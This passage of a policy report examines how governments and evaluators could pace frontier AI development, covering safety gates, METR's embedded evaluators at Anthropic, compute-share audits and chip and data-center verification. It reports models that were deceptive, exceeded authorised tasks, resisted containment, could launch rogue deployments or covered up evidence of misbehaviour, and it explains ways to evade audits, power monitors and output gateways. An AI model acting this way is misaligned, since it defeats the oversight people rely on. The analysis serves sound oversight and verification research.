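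Together, the reviews suggest that outside experts can find weak points in a safety case and roughly judge whether the risk is low, but not that anyone can reliably tell a monthly risk of 0.8% from one of 1.2%. A requirement that rules out specific failures, such as missing monitoring or a test that the model could recognise, would demand less precision than a numerical limit on risk.

### Stopping a release and stopping development

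Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds. The company had planned to release the model in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

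This shows that a safety gate can lead a company to give up a planned product. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing releases. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results itself. Its competitors were free to continue similar work, whereas coordinated pausing would have required them to pause too. The interruption was also short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

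A company that shelves a release can still use the model internally. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. These models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed that the strongest could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

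Staff at the two companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would satisfy a rule about releases, but the company would still be running a model it could not reliably control, and possibly using it for AI research. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

Amodei's proposal for compulsory tests has a similar gap. Testers would check whether a model could dangerously accelerate AI research, but the government's power would be over deployment. If deployment means only release to customers, a company whose model failed this test could still use it for AI research internally. His later proposal for a 60-to-90-day wait does restrict internal use, but only temporarily.

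Companies' own policies don't reliably impose such requirements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces Nathan Calvin's complaints about Anthropic. Calvin points out that the company's "frontier compliance framework" contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. He also objects that the third version of its main safety policy dropped a commitment to slow or stop development unilaterally if the company could not provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends both decisions as necessary for flexibility.

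Safety requirements for development would have to be met before a large training run, before staff start using the new model, and before they give it more access or independence. Much of the evidence wouldn't exist before the training run, because nobody can test a model that hasn't been trained. The company would have to argue that the run was safe using evidence from earlier models and its plans for stopping the run if something went wrong.

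### Flexibility and abuse

A company under pressure to release a product will try to convince its assessors that its models are safe. The AI Futures Project thinks it is hard to build an institution that can withstand this, and worries that a badly run system could crowd out rules that are harder to manipulate. A compute limit leaves less to argue about. A company can dispute how an auditor classified some of its chips, but it can't simply claim that its research is unusually safe.

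Politicians could abuse the same discretion. A government that disliked one company could choose hostile assessors or give more weight to the most pessimistic ones, and the company would have trouble proving bias. A government could also be lenient with a company it favoured. Compute limits apply to every company equally, and the AI Futures Project thinks they would make corruption easier to detect because violations are more clear-cut.

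Amodei would restrict the power to block models to his four risk areas and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Such protections can also make the power hard to use. Calvin complains that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress seemed to set an enormously high bar for blocking a company's AI systems. If officials had to prove that a catastrophe was likely, they could rarely act on evidence like METR's, which mostly shows that a company has not ruled one out. Putting the burden of proof on the company would solve this but make it easier to punish a company unfairly.

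Even with honest assessors, a company can meet a monthly risk ceiling by keeping its current models under control, without doing the longer-term research it will need for much more capable ones. The ceiling might also miss harm that happens elsewhere, such as a foreign competitor stealing a model or distilling it (training its own model on the outputs). The AI Futures Project acknowledges both limitations. The first is a reason to keep a minimum share of compute for safety research even after a risk ceiling is in place.

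### Combining limits, gates and speed rules

Leicht would use input limits, safety gates and speed limits in sequence, and each can make up for a weakness in the others. A government could start with input limits while assessors gain experience. But a company with little compute can still build a dangerous model if its methods are efficient enough. A safety gate can catch that model if the assessors have time to understand it.

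Leicht worries that if AI systems rapidly build their successors, even independent inspectors with continuing access inside a company, known as embedded evaluators, may be unable to tell whether development is safe. If a company produced a new model every week, a monthly risk estimate would have to cover about four models that did not exist when the assessors made it. A speed limit would prevent this by capping how much capabilities could improve before the next assessment. But a speed limit alone would let a company build a dangerous model as long as it did so slowly.

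The AI Futures Project recommends a similar progression. It would begin with a temporary pause if necessary, move to compute shares or a rule on the age of models used for research, and introduce a risk ceiling once competent assessors were available. It chose this order because the better options take more preparation, whereas Leicht also wants the options to compensate for one another's weaknesses.

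Some preparation could start before any ceiling exists. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies give assessors details of safety incidents and how they divide their compute. It also suggests that they disclose whether they have trained their models to appear safer than they are, because an assessor unaware of such training could mistake its effect for evidence of safety.

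## Independent inspectors inside AI companies

Compute shares, waiting periods and risk ceilings all depend on someone outside the company knowing what happens inside it. Companies can grant very different amounts of access, and some of these limits require much more access than others.

| Level of access | Limits it could check |
|---|---|
| Published information | Whether safety research was published; rough total compute |
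| Answers to set questions | Any limit, but only on the company's word |
| Tests on internal models | Capability thresholds |
| Employee-level system access | Compute shares, waiting periods, caps on training runs |
| Permanent presence | Risk ceilings and other continuing safety requirements |

Published information shows little of a company's internal work. For example, nobody can tell from Anthropic's public posts whether its researchers wait 14 days before using a new model.

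Inspectors can learn more by asking the company set questions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in October 2025, the company provided internal documents and written answers, and key employees gave interviews. An inspector could similarly ask what date a model finished training or what share of compute served customers. The company would still supply all the evidence, so this approach works best if the law punishes false answers.

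Tests on internal models let inspectors produce some evidence themselves. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days to test it and could see the model's reasoning. But METR ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and a staff interview. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary. Tests like these can show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, but not what the company uses the model for or whether the company has a stronger one.

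Inspectors need the same access to job records and logs of model use as the company's own engineers to properly check a compute share or a waiting period. A permanent team can also follow changes between reports and hear about problems that nobody has written down. This matters most for a risk ceiling, because the assessors have to estimate the coming month's risk.

Even a permanent team might not learn about chips that the company keeps off its books, which is one reason for hardware-based checks.

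### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes and finished models. In November, Amodei made embedded evaluators one of five principles for AI legislation.

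Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to use outside auditors or evaluators, and the government later set a deadline of 31 December for meeting that pledge.

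The Ukrainian news site Internetua (2026) reported that six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space, and roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk assessment teams. It also reported that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

METR will publish its own assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

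Anthropic had a broader right to redact in METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could remove any non-public information, perhaps because the two sides had agreed terms for that project earlier. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

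That is a reasonable concern, since publishing a faster way to do AI research would work against pacing. But the redaction leaves outsiders dependent on METR's judgement about the acceleration that might trigger a slowdown. A government could reduce this dependence by having a second evaluator examine the unredacted evidence.

METR is funded mainly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier companies, though it uses a significant amount of free model access from the companies it assesses. According to its *Updates*, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

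The evaluators have no power to stop a training run or delay a release. A month before Anthropic announced its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The promise not to veto publication makes the arrangement stronger than it was, but Anthropic can still end it.

### Access at OpenAI, Google and Meta

In METR's pilot assessment in February and March, all four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not yet make such deployments hard to shut down.

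A company could leave the pilot without public notice before it approved the use of its non-public information. It could also redact that information, and METR mentioned the redactions only if it thought they mattered a great deal to its conclusions. No company could veto the final report, but METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them.

METR admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its choices. It rarely pushed back on redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly supported nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The report is therefore not a reliable way to judge which of the four companies is most open.

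OpenAI has since allowed a closer inspection. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned behaviour and had found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in March. METR lists no comparable exercise at Google or Meta, though other evaluators may have worked there. METR tentatively plans to repeat the industry-wide assessment in late 2026.

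### Checking a claim of 70%

Suppose a company with 100,000 chips reports that 70% of its compute served outside customers during a 30-day month. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, so the company had 72 million chip-hours available and is claiming that it used 50.4 million of them for customers.

The inspector starts with the job records, which list the account, model, number of chips and running time for each job. The chip-hours for all the jobs should add up to the total the fleet had available. If the fleet had 72 million chip-hours available and the records add up to only 68 million, the company has to explain what happened to the other 4 million.

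Next, the inspector compares the customer jobs with the bills. Suppose customers paid for 200 trillion tokens, and tests show that a chip produces about 5 million tokens an hour. The bills then account for 40 million chip-hours, or about 56% of the fleet's capacity. The inspector still has to explain a gap of 10.4 million chip-hours, and there are at least three possibilities:

- The chips were waiting for busy periods and produced few tokens.
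- They served free users, who don't receive bills. In this case, the tokens left the data center.
- They generated practice attempts for reinforcement learning. The chips produced many tokens, but most stayed inside the company.

Network and power records can help distinguish these cases. The rule also has to specify whether chips on standby for customers count as customer use. If they do, the company has a reason to reserve more chips than it needs and run experiments on the extra ones at night.

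The inspector then chooses which staff to interview, rather than letting the company select them. Salespeople should recognise the largest customers, and engineers should know where the data for the latest training run came from.

Inspectors could still miss falsely classified jobs. If an outside company buys access, generates training data and later sends it back, the job records, bills and network traffic all look like ordinary business. An inspector who looked only at sales couldn't tell whether the AI company was obeying a ban on buying such data. Tracing the data in a new training run back to its origin would be better. If employees share servers with customers, their research jobs could also be counted in the customer total.

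An inspector can't read every job, so sampling is necessary. If a share m of customer work is mislabelled and the inspector recognises a mislabelled job with probability r, then for a random sample of n jobs

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − m × r)ⁿ

The gap of 10.4 million chip-hours is about a fifth of the claimed customer work. If the whole gap is mislabelled work and the inspector always recognises such jobs, a sample of 14 jobs, weighted by chip-hours, has a 96% chance of including one. If the inspector recognises only one in ten, a similar chance of finding one requires a sample of about 150. A larger sample won't help if the false jobs look exactly like real ones.

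The records could also be wrong. In October, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said companies should protect the tools they use to monitor those systems as security-critical infrastructure. An inspector should therefore have a copy of the job records that neither the company's staff nor its AI agents can change.

### The comparison with banks

Amodei cites banking as a precedent because regulators sometimes station supervisors inside large banks. Their access is similar to METR's, but US bank supervisors work for the government and can demand records. Their agencies can also fine a bank or order it to change its practices, whereas METR can't order anything. METR can publish its findings, while bank supervisors keep most of theirs confidential.

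Bank supervisors have failed even with these powers. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and, when they did find problems, had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. An AI company could likewise receive warnings from its evaluators for months without changing anything, unless each serious warning came with a deadline and a penalty for missing it.

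To meet sales targets, Wells Fargo employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for. In 2017, the bank's main federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, reviewed its own work and found that its examiners had known in 2010 about 700 whistleblower complaints that staff were gaming the sales incentives. It found no evidence that the examiners had made the bank investigate the cause.

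Supervisors can also become too close to the people they supervise. In 2009, an internal report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York described a culture in which staff deferred to banks and hesitated to speak up. One interviewee had seen this happen within three weeks of starting the job. Rotating inspectors between companies would help, as would restricting those companies from hiring them afterwards. US law already prevents many senior bank examiners from working for a bank they supervised until a year after they leave government.

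### Whistleblowers

Employees who work with the systems every day may notice cheating that an inspector misses. The AI Futures Project thinks interviewing potential whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be enough to verify compute shares if the penalties for cheating were harsh. It would still prefer to also have auditors with extensive access.

Whistleblowing is more reliable when more people know about a false report. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 5% chance of revealing it within a year. The chance that at least one speaks up is 92% if 50 people know, but 23% if five do. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will see how a company uses its chips, so whistleblowing may become less reliable just when pacing becomes more urgent.

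Legal protection is also incomplete. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so someone in the billing department who noticed a suspicious customer might not qualify. The law covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to nonprofit evaluators such as METR. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR, but the law doesn't give them a right to do so.

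Contracts can also discourage employees from speaking out. OpenAI's exit agreements once barred departing staff from criticising the company and put their vested equity at risk. OpenAI dropped those terms in 2024 after they became public.

### Trade secrets and conflicts of interest

An inspector who works at several competing companies learns secrets about each that the others would like to know. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename.

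An evaluator that stores such information also becomes a target for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

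Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it. METR meets the financial criteria better than a commercial auditor paid by the company it audits. Accenture is a less obvious fit because it has had a business partnership with Anthropic since December 2025.

Personal relationships are harder to exclude. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if its staff who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent as financial auditors. METR has still criticised Anthropic publicly, including in its May review of the company's February risk report. This is some evidence of independence, though outsiders can't see any criticisms it withheld.

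In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) proposes that evaluators publish as much of their underlying evidence as possible. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. She argues that if other scientists can examine the evidence, they can tell which evaluators are competent, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. She also thinks it is too early to focus on verification, because companies' claims about safety are too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove. This is a serious problem for a risk ceiling but less so for a compute share, where the company gives a number and the inspector can count chips.

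### Finding enough inspectors

METR's website lists 27 technical staff, not counting its leadership. Placing six inspectors at each of five frontier companies would take 30 people, leaving METR with nobody to design tests or investigate incidents. Sharing inspectors between companies would reduce the number needed but increase the risk of leaking secrets. METR has $71 million in new commitments, so finding suitable people may be harder than paying them.

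Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests would also let less experienced inspectors do more of the routine work.

AI systems could do some of the inspection work by reading every job record and passing suspicious ones to a person. But the inspector has to choose which model to use. The company's own model might share the flaws of the systems it is checking, or the company could have trained it to be lenient. A competitor's model might expose trade secrets unless it ran on isolated machines. A model with public weights could run on the inspector's own computers, but it would probably be less capable than the systems under inspection.

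Inspectors could test an AI auditor by planting mislabelled jobs among the real ones and counting how many it finds. They would need to keep changing the planted jobs and hide them from the company, so that the company could not train its systems to avoid only the tricks the auditor already knows.

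## Technical checks on chips and data centers

A government can send inspectors into its own country's companies and punish those that lie, but it has far fewer ways to check a rival country's companies. If the United States and China agreed to limit frontier training, each would want evidence that the other was complying. But neither would let the other's experts read its companies' code or copy their models, and neither would trust records written by the other's engineers.

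IFP thinks that with today's tools, a reliable international agreement would probably depend on intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centers. It warns that an effort to pace AI development could then become a pause, because governments can confirm that a data center is off much more easily than they can confirm that it is obeying a partial limit.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the research organization RAND, breaks the problem into parts. In simplified form, the countries have to find the AI chips, check whether declared chips did the work their owners claim, and detect anything undeclared, whether extra work on declared chips or a whole data center. The paper considers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so ordinary businesses and university labs would mostly escape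 monitoring.

### Finding the chips

A chip registry starts from manufacturers' sales records and lists each chip's serial number, owner and location. Officials compare the list with what inspectors count on site. IFP wants the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, to keep such a registry.

A registry of American chips would miss many chips. IFP estimates that the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power, but only a tenfold advantage in access to it. It attributes the difference to approved sales, smuggling, chips that foreign factories may make for Chinese front companies, and cloud rental. The registry would lose track of smuggled chips and omit chips made in China, so a shared registry would also need production records from Chinese factories.

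A location check can test whether a registered chip is where its owner says. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret built-in key, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km per millisecond × (reply time ÷ 2)

If a chip replies to the server within two milliseconds, it is at most 200 kilometres away. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's key and uses it to reply from another device near the server. An offline chip can't reply, so its owner would have to explain every missing reply.

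Even an accurate location check may not show who is using a chip. According to IFP, the White House says the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on NVIDIA chips in Thailand that it used through a cloud service. A location check would have correctly placed those chips in Thailand but not shown that Moonshot was renting them.

### Recording a data center's traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway for all data entering or leaving a data center. The gateway computes a hash of each batch of data and sends only the hashes to the country checking the data center. That country can later pick a hash and demand the original data, which the operator must send to a secure facility for checking. Altered data would produce a different hash, so the operator can't change the record afterwards without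 being detected.

Optical splitters give each side a copy of the light signal, so neither country has to trust the other's processors. The operator can confirm that only hashes leave the building, and the other country can confirm that nobody changed them. To remove places where messages could be hidden, the gateway overwrites unused fields in the data packets with random numbers that both sides help generate. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no information.

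The largest remaining leak is in the AI model's answers. Several next words are often reasonable, and an operator could encode a secret in the choice between them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token would get through even if the other country re-ran the outputs. In the worst case, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

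Nobody has built the gateway yet. The team's software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data center link carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,600 times as much. Specialized hardware already processes traffic at that speed. The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small group of engineers.

A tap at the entrance also can't detect a training run that stays inside the building. Taps on the cables between chips could detect one, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange data. But Baker and colleagues list analyzing that traffic as an open problem, and the strongest versions of this approach would require new hardware next to the chips.

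### Chips that report on their own work

A chip with suitable security features can record which program it ran. It checks the software when it starts, computes a hash of the program and signs the hash with a key that the software can't read. The other country then compares the hash with a list of approved programs. NVIDIA's Confidential Computing system already offers a limited version of this. Baker and colleagues think built-in features could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method.

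Both countries have to trust the chip, which is difficult because its designer or factory could have added a hidden flaw, and its owner has physical possession and plenty of time to attack it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey which concluded that no single technique for checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Software updates can't repair a sabotaged circuit, and chips without adequate security might have to be replaced.

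Chips also report physical measurements such as power use, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine of these measurements once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and caused no measurable slowdown. A more detailed method they cite increases running time by 1,200% to 5,300%.

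The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of other work. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest workloads, which the researchers had disguised in ways that were new to the classifier.

These results also assume that the owner can't falsify the readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) points out that an operator could invent them, or replay readings from a permitted job while running a hidden one. The tamper-resistant monitoring needed to prevent this does not exist yet, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

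### Cryptographic proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the other country does not have to trust the chip. The operator first publishes a hash-like commitment to a model's weights. When the model produces an output, the operator computes a mathematical proof that the output came from the model with those weights. The other country can check the proof without learning the weights.

Producing these proofs for frontier models takes far too much extra computing, according to IFP. Prizes might help reduce the computing needed. ZPrize, an industry-funded competition, paid out more than $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography. Its average speedups ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times, with one category reaching 150 times.

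Even if proofs added no computing overhead, they would cover only the computation that the operator chose to prove, so they couldn't show that the chips did nothing else. Kimpson and colleagues also cite research in which a "hollow" model passed proofs of inference using little computing power, so a valid proof may not establish that the declared work used as much as it should have.

### Re-running samples of work

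Repeating a few jobs takes much less computation than proving all of them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a system in which the operator logs every input and output, along with the model version, code version and random seed. An isolated server then repeats a random selection of the jobs. The operator must not be able to predict which jobs will be repeated, or it could cheat on the others.

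Running the same job twice doesn't always give identical results. Chips round numbers after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical test that measures how much results vary between honest setups and flags an operator whose results fall outside that range. An operator could still hide something within the permitted variation.

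Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of this variation is predictable. Results matched to the last bit if the log recorded the chip type, exact weights, software versions, batch size (the number of requests processed together), and how the model was split among chips. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Earlier solutions slowed inference by about 20%, while this one mainly requires the operator to log one extra number at each step.

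Cankaya also wrote software that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces how several NVIDIA chips round numbers, so a country could check a rival's work without owning the same chips. In tests on a small model, the software matched the chips' intermediate results exactly.

The rounding can also reveal hidden work. If an operator secretly adds its own requests to a batch of customers' requests, the batch size changes, which often slightly changes the declared outputs. But for inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens, the stage in which the model reads the input gave the same results whatever the batch size, so some added requests would be undetectable at that stage.

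If an operator misreports 0.1% of its jobs, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them, however many jobs there are in total. Cankaya estimates that the raw arithmetic for such a sample each day would occupy about three server processors. A sample ten times as large, made up of much longer jobs, would need about 275. Both figures probably need multiplying by at least ten to account for the extra computation of imitating the rounding, but that is still very few processors compared with a large data center.

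Cankaya tested only inference. Training software more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order, although alternatives exist and leading developers already prefer them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that also covers fine-tuning. Secure hardware recomputes selected blocks of the work and compares them with logged hashes, which again requires trusting the hardware.

Re-running jobs also can only check jobs that are in the log. An operator could report every customer request truthfully and still train a model on the same chips without logging the training run. To catch this, the other country needs an independent measure of how busy the chips are.

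### Measuring electricity

Every computation uses electricity, which a country can measure with its own sensors. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 chip. The monitoring software was trained on current readings from permitted work and flagged anything different, so it needed no examples of cheating. It caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference jobs, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

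At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine or filter them. The test also used one chip and a very small model.

An operator could attack the method by secretly training while the other country records what permitted work looks like. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss one form of hidden training. The monitor raised no alarms on honest work and still caught undisguised training, so a simple test would not have revealed the problem.

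A single meter for the whole building would be easier to install. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from two meter readings a second.

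The best disguise they found was to vary the amount of work in each training step. It hid up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the software still caught 87% of runs disguised this way within a day. In a small experiment, training an equally good model with this disguise took 93% more computation. The researchers had no power measurements from real data centers, which companies keep private. They also did not test a battery that charges and discharges with each step, which could make the building's power use look flat.

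Power use is a poor measure of how much computing took place, because the energy an operation uses depends on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's settings. An operator can run declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy saved for hidden work. In measurements on A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found a schedule that hid work equal to at least 41% of the chip's declared capacity. In theory, the worst case was 116%, because hidden work can use a faster number format. Giving the other country extra rights, such as re-running declared work under the same conditions, could lower the limit to 5.9%.

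### Limiting a data center to inference

The countries could also make training impractical instead of watching for it. Network equipment outside the chips could cap how quickly groups of chips exchange data, an approach that Cankaya and colleagues trace to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Inference can work under the cap because each group holds its own copy of the model and sends out mostly text. The cap would slow large-scale training because the groups must repeatedly share updates to the whole model.

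If a model has a trillion weights and each update takes two bytes per weight, a group of 64 chips has to send 16 trillion bits every time it shares an update. This takes about 0.6 seconds if each chip has a 400-gigabit link, but 27 minutes under a cap of 10 gigabits a second for the whole group. The same group would need only 0.2 gigabits a second to serve text at 2,000 tokens per chip per second, with 200 bytes of data per token.

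| Training run with 100,000 steps | Exchange time without a cap | Exchange time with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Groups share updates after every step | 17 hours | 5 years |
| Groups share updates every 500 steps | 2 minutes | 4 days |

The second row shows the main weakness. Researchers have trained smaller models with exchanges only every few hundred steps. If this works for frontier models, a cap low enough to prevent training might also interfere with inference. A cap also does little against reinforcement learning, because the practice attempts are a form of inference. Nor does it do much against training small models within one group.

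The conversion would suit a temporary pause like the one the AI Futures Project suggests, in which all compute serves outside customers. It could also help with a partial limit. For example, a company that had to devote 70% of its compute to customers could convert data centers holding 70% of its chips, and inspectors could concentrate on the remaining data centers.

An operator could undo the conversion by adding cables, so the other country would also need to watch the building. Scher and Thiergart think joint monitoring of data center perimeters and entrances is highly feasible and could be ready in under two years, since existing fences and cameras would probably be enough. Cameras inside could show whether anyone adds, removes or modifies chips.

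### A data center that declares only inference

Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips and its operator declares that they run only inference. A monitor records the traffic between servers, a meter measures the building's power, and the other country re-runs 3,200 randomly chosen jobs each day. The operator could try to hide training in several ways.

| Operator's method | Re-run jobs | Traffic between servers | Power |
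|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on 1,000 chips declared idle | Match | Regular exchanges between supposedly idle chips | Too high for idle chips |
| Trains on 1,000 chips and invents jobs to account for them | Invented jobs fail | Regular exchanges that the jobs don't explain | May show a training rhythm |
| Trains in the gaps between real jobs | Match | More data than the jobs need | May show a training rhythm |
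| Generates its own training data through a friendly customer | Match | Normal | Normal |

Invented jobs are the easiest to catch. If they make up a tenth of the log, a sample of 50 jobs has a 99.5% chance of including one. An operator that falsified only 0.1% of its jobs would still have a 96% chance of being caught on the first day, and it would free up only about ten chips. Ten H100s running at the speed used in MIRI's calculation would need more than three years to reach its limit of 10²⁴ operations.

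Training in the gaps is harder to find because every logged job is genuine. If Kimpson and colleagues' single-chip measurements held for the whole building, the operator could hide the work of about 4,100 chips without raising total energy use above a plausible level. With the extra rights, that number would fall to about 590.

The traffic between servers is then the best evidence. The other country can pick a recorded exchange and ask which declared job produced it. The operator might claim it was copying a new version of a model to more servers, which inference data centers do routinely. If the groups shared updates only every few hundred steps, there would be few exchanges to explain. Training within a single server would send no traffic over the monitored cables, though one server usually has only about eight chips.

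None of these checks would catch the friendly customer, who is as hard to spot by checking chips and data centers as by reading a company's sales records. Human inspectors or intelligence agencies would have to trace what happens to the data.

### Looking for undeclared data centers

Monitoring declared data centers achieves little if a country has a large hidden one. At the chip speed MIRI assumes, 100,000 hidden H100s could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two months, while 10,000 would need 19 months. But 10,000 could exceed MIRI's much lower limit on training compute in just over a day.

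An H100 needs very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, counting cooling and other equipment. A site with 100,000 of them would draw about 140 megawatts and need large electrical and cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph, and infrared sensors can detect the heat. A site with 10,000 would draw about 14 megawatts, so an operator could more easily disguise it as a factory or an ordinary data center. Neither photographs nor heat readings would show whether the computers inside used AI chips, or whether they were training a model.

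IFP wants US intelligence agencies to combine these images with intercepted communications, human sources and records of the chip supply chain. Its precedent is nuclear material tracking, in which national intelligence supports international inspectors. Supply chain records may provide the best lead. If a factory produced 50,000 more chips than the declared data centers contain, investigators would know roughly how much undeclared compute to look for, even if they didn't know where it was.

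This work can begin without the other country's permission, and IFP expects governments to depend on it if they make a deal before the technical tools are ready. But an agency that finds a hidden data center may not want to reveal how it found it. Baker and colleagues therefore list the difficulty of showing the evidence to third parties as a major disadvantage.

### The proposed consortium

IFP reports that barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, by some optimistic counts. Its August report, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), proposes an AI Verification Consortium led jointly by CAISI and industry. The consortium would decide what governments need to verify and by when, give grants to technical teams, and coordinate several larger projects.

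The first is a set of hardware testbeds where researchers could build monitoring devices and try to break them. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions. IFP hopes that AI and cloud companies will contribute the equipment.

Small prizes would reward solutions to well-defined problems, such as recognising training from chip measurements or producing cryptographic proofs with less computation. In a larger contest, each team would run real AI work on its own cluster and make mock agreements with the others. A team could win money by breaking an agreement without getting caught or by proving that another team had broken one. This would test the tools against people with a reason to defeat them, which most experiments so far have not done.

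The consortium would also coordinate building a fully verifiable data center, probably through pilot projects. The aim is to show that the separate tools work together on frontier models at a reasonable cost. US intelligence agencies would try to defeat the system. Separately, IFP wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build prototypes, as it did in the 1960s for monitoring Soviet compliance with a nuclear test ban.

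IFP named possible funders for the consortium, testbeds, prizes and data center, but no committed budget. The closest thing to existing funding was $1.5 billion over ten years for X-Labs, a National Science Foundation programme that could support verification research but has a much broader purpose. IFP said the company Lucid Computing and others were developing the idea for the larger contest.

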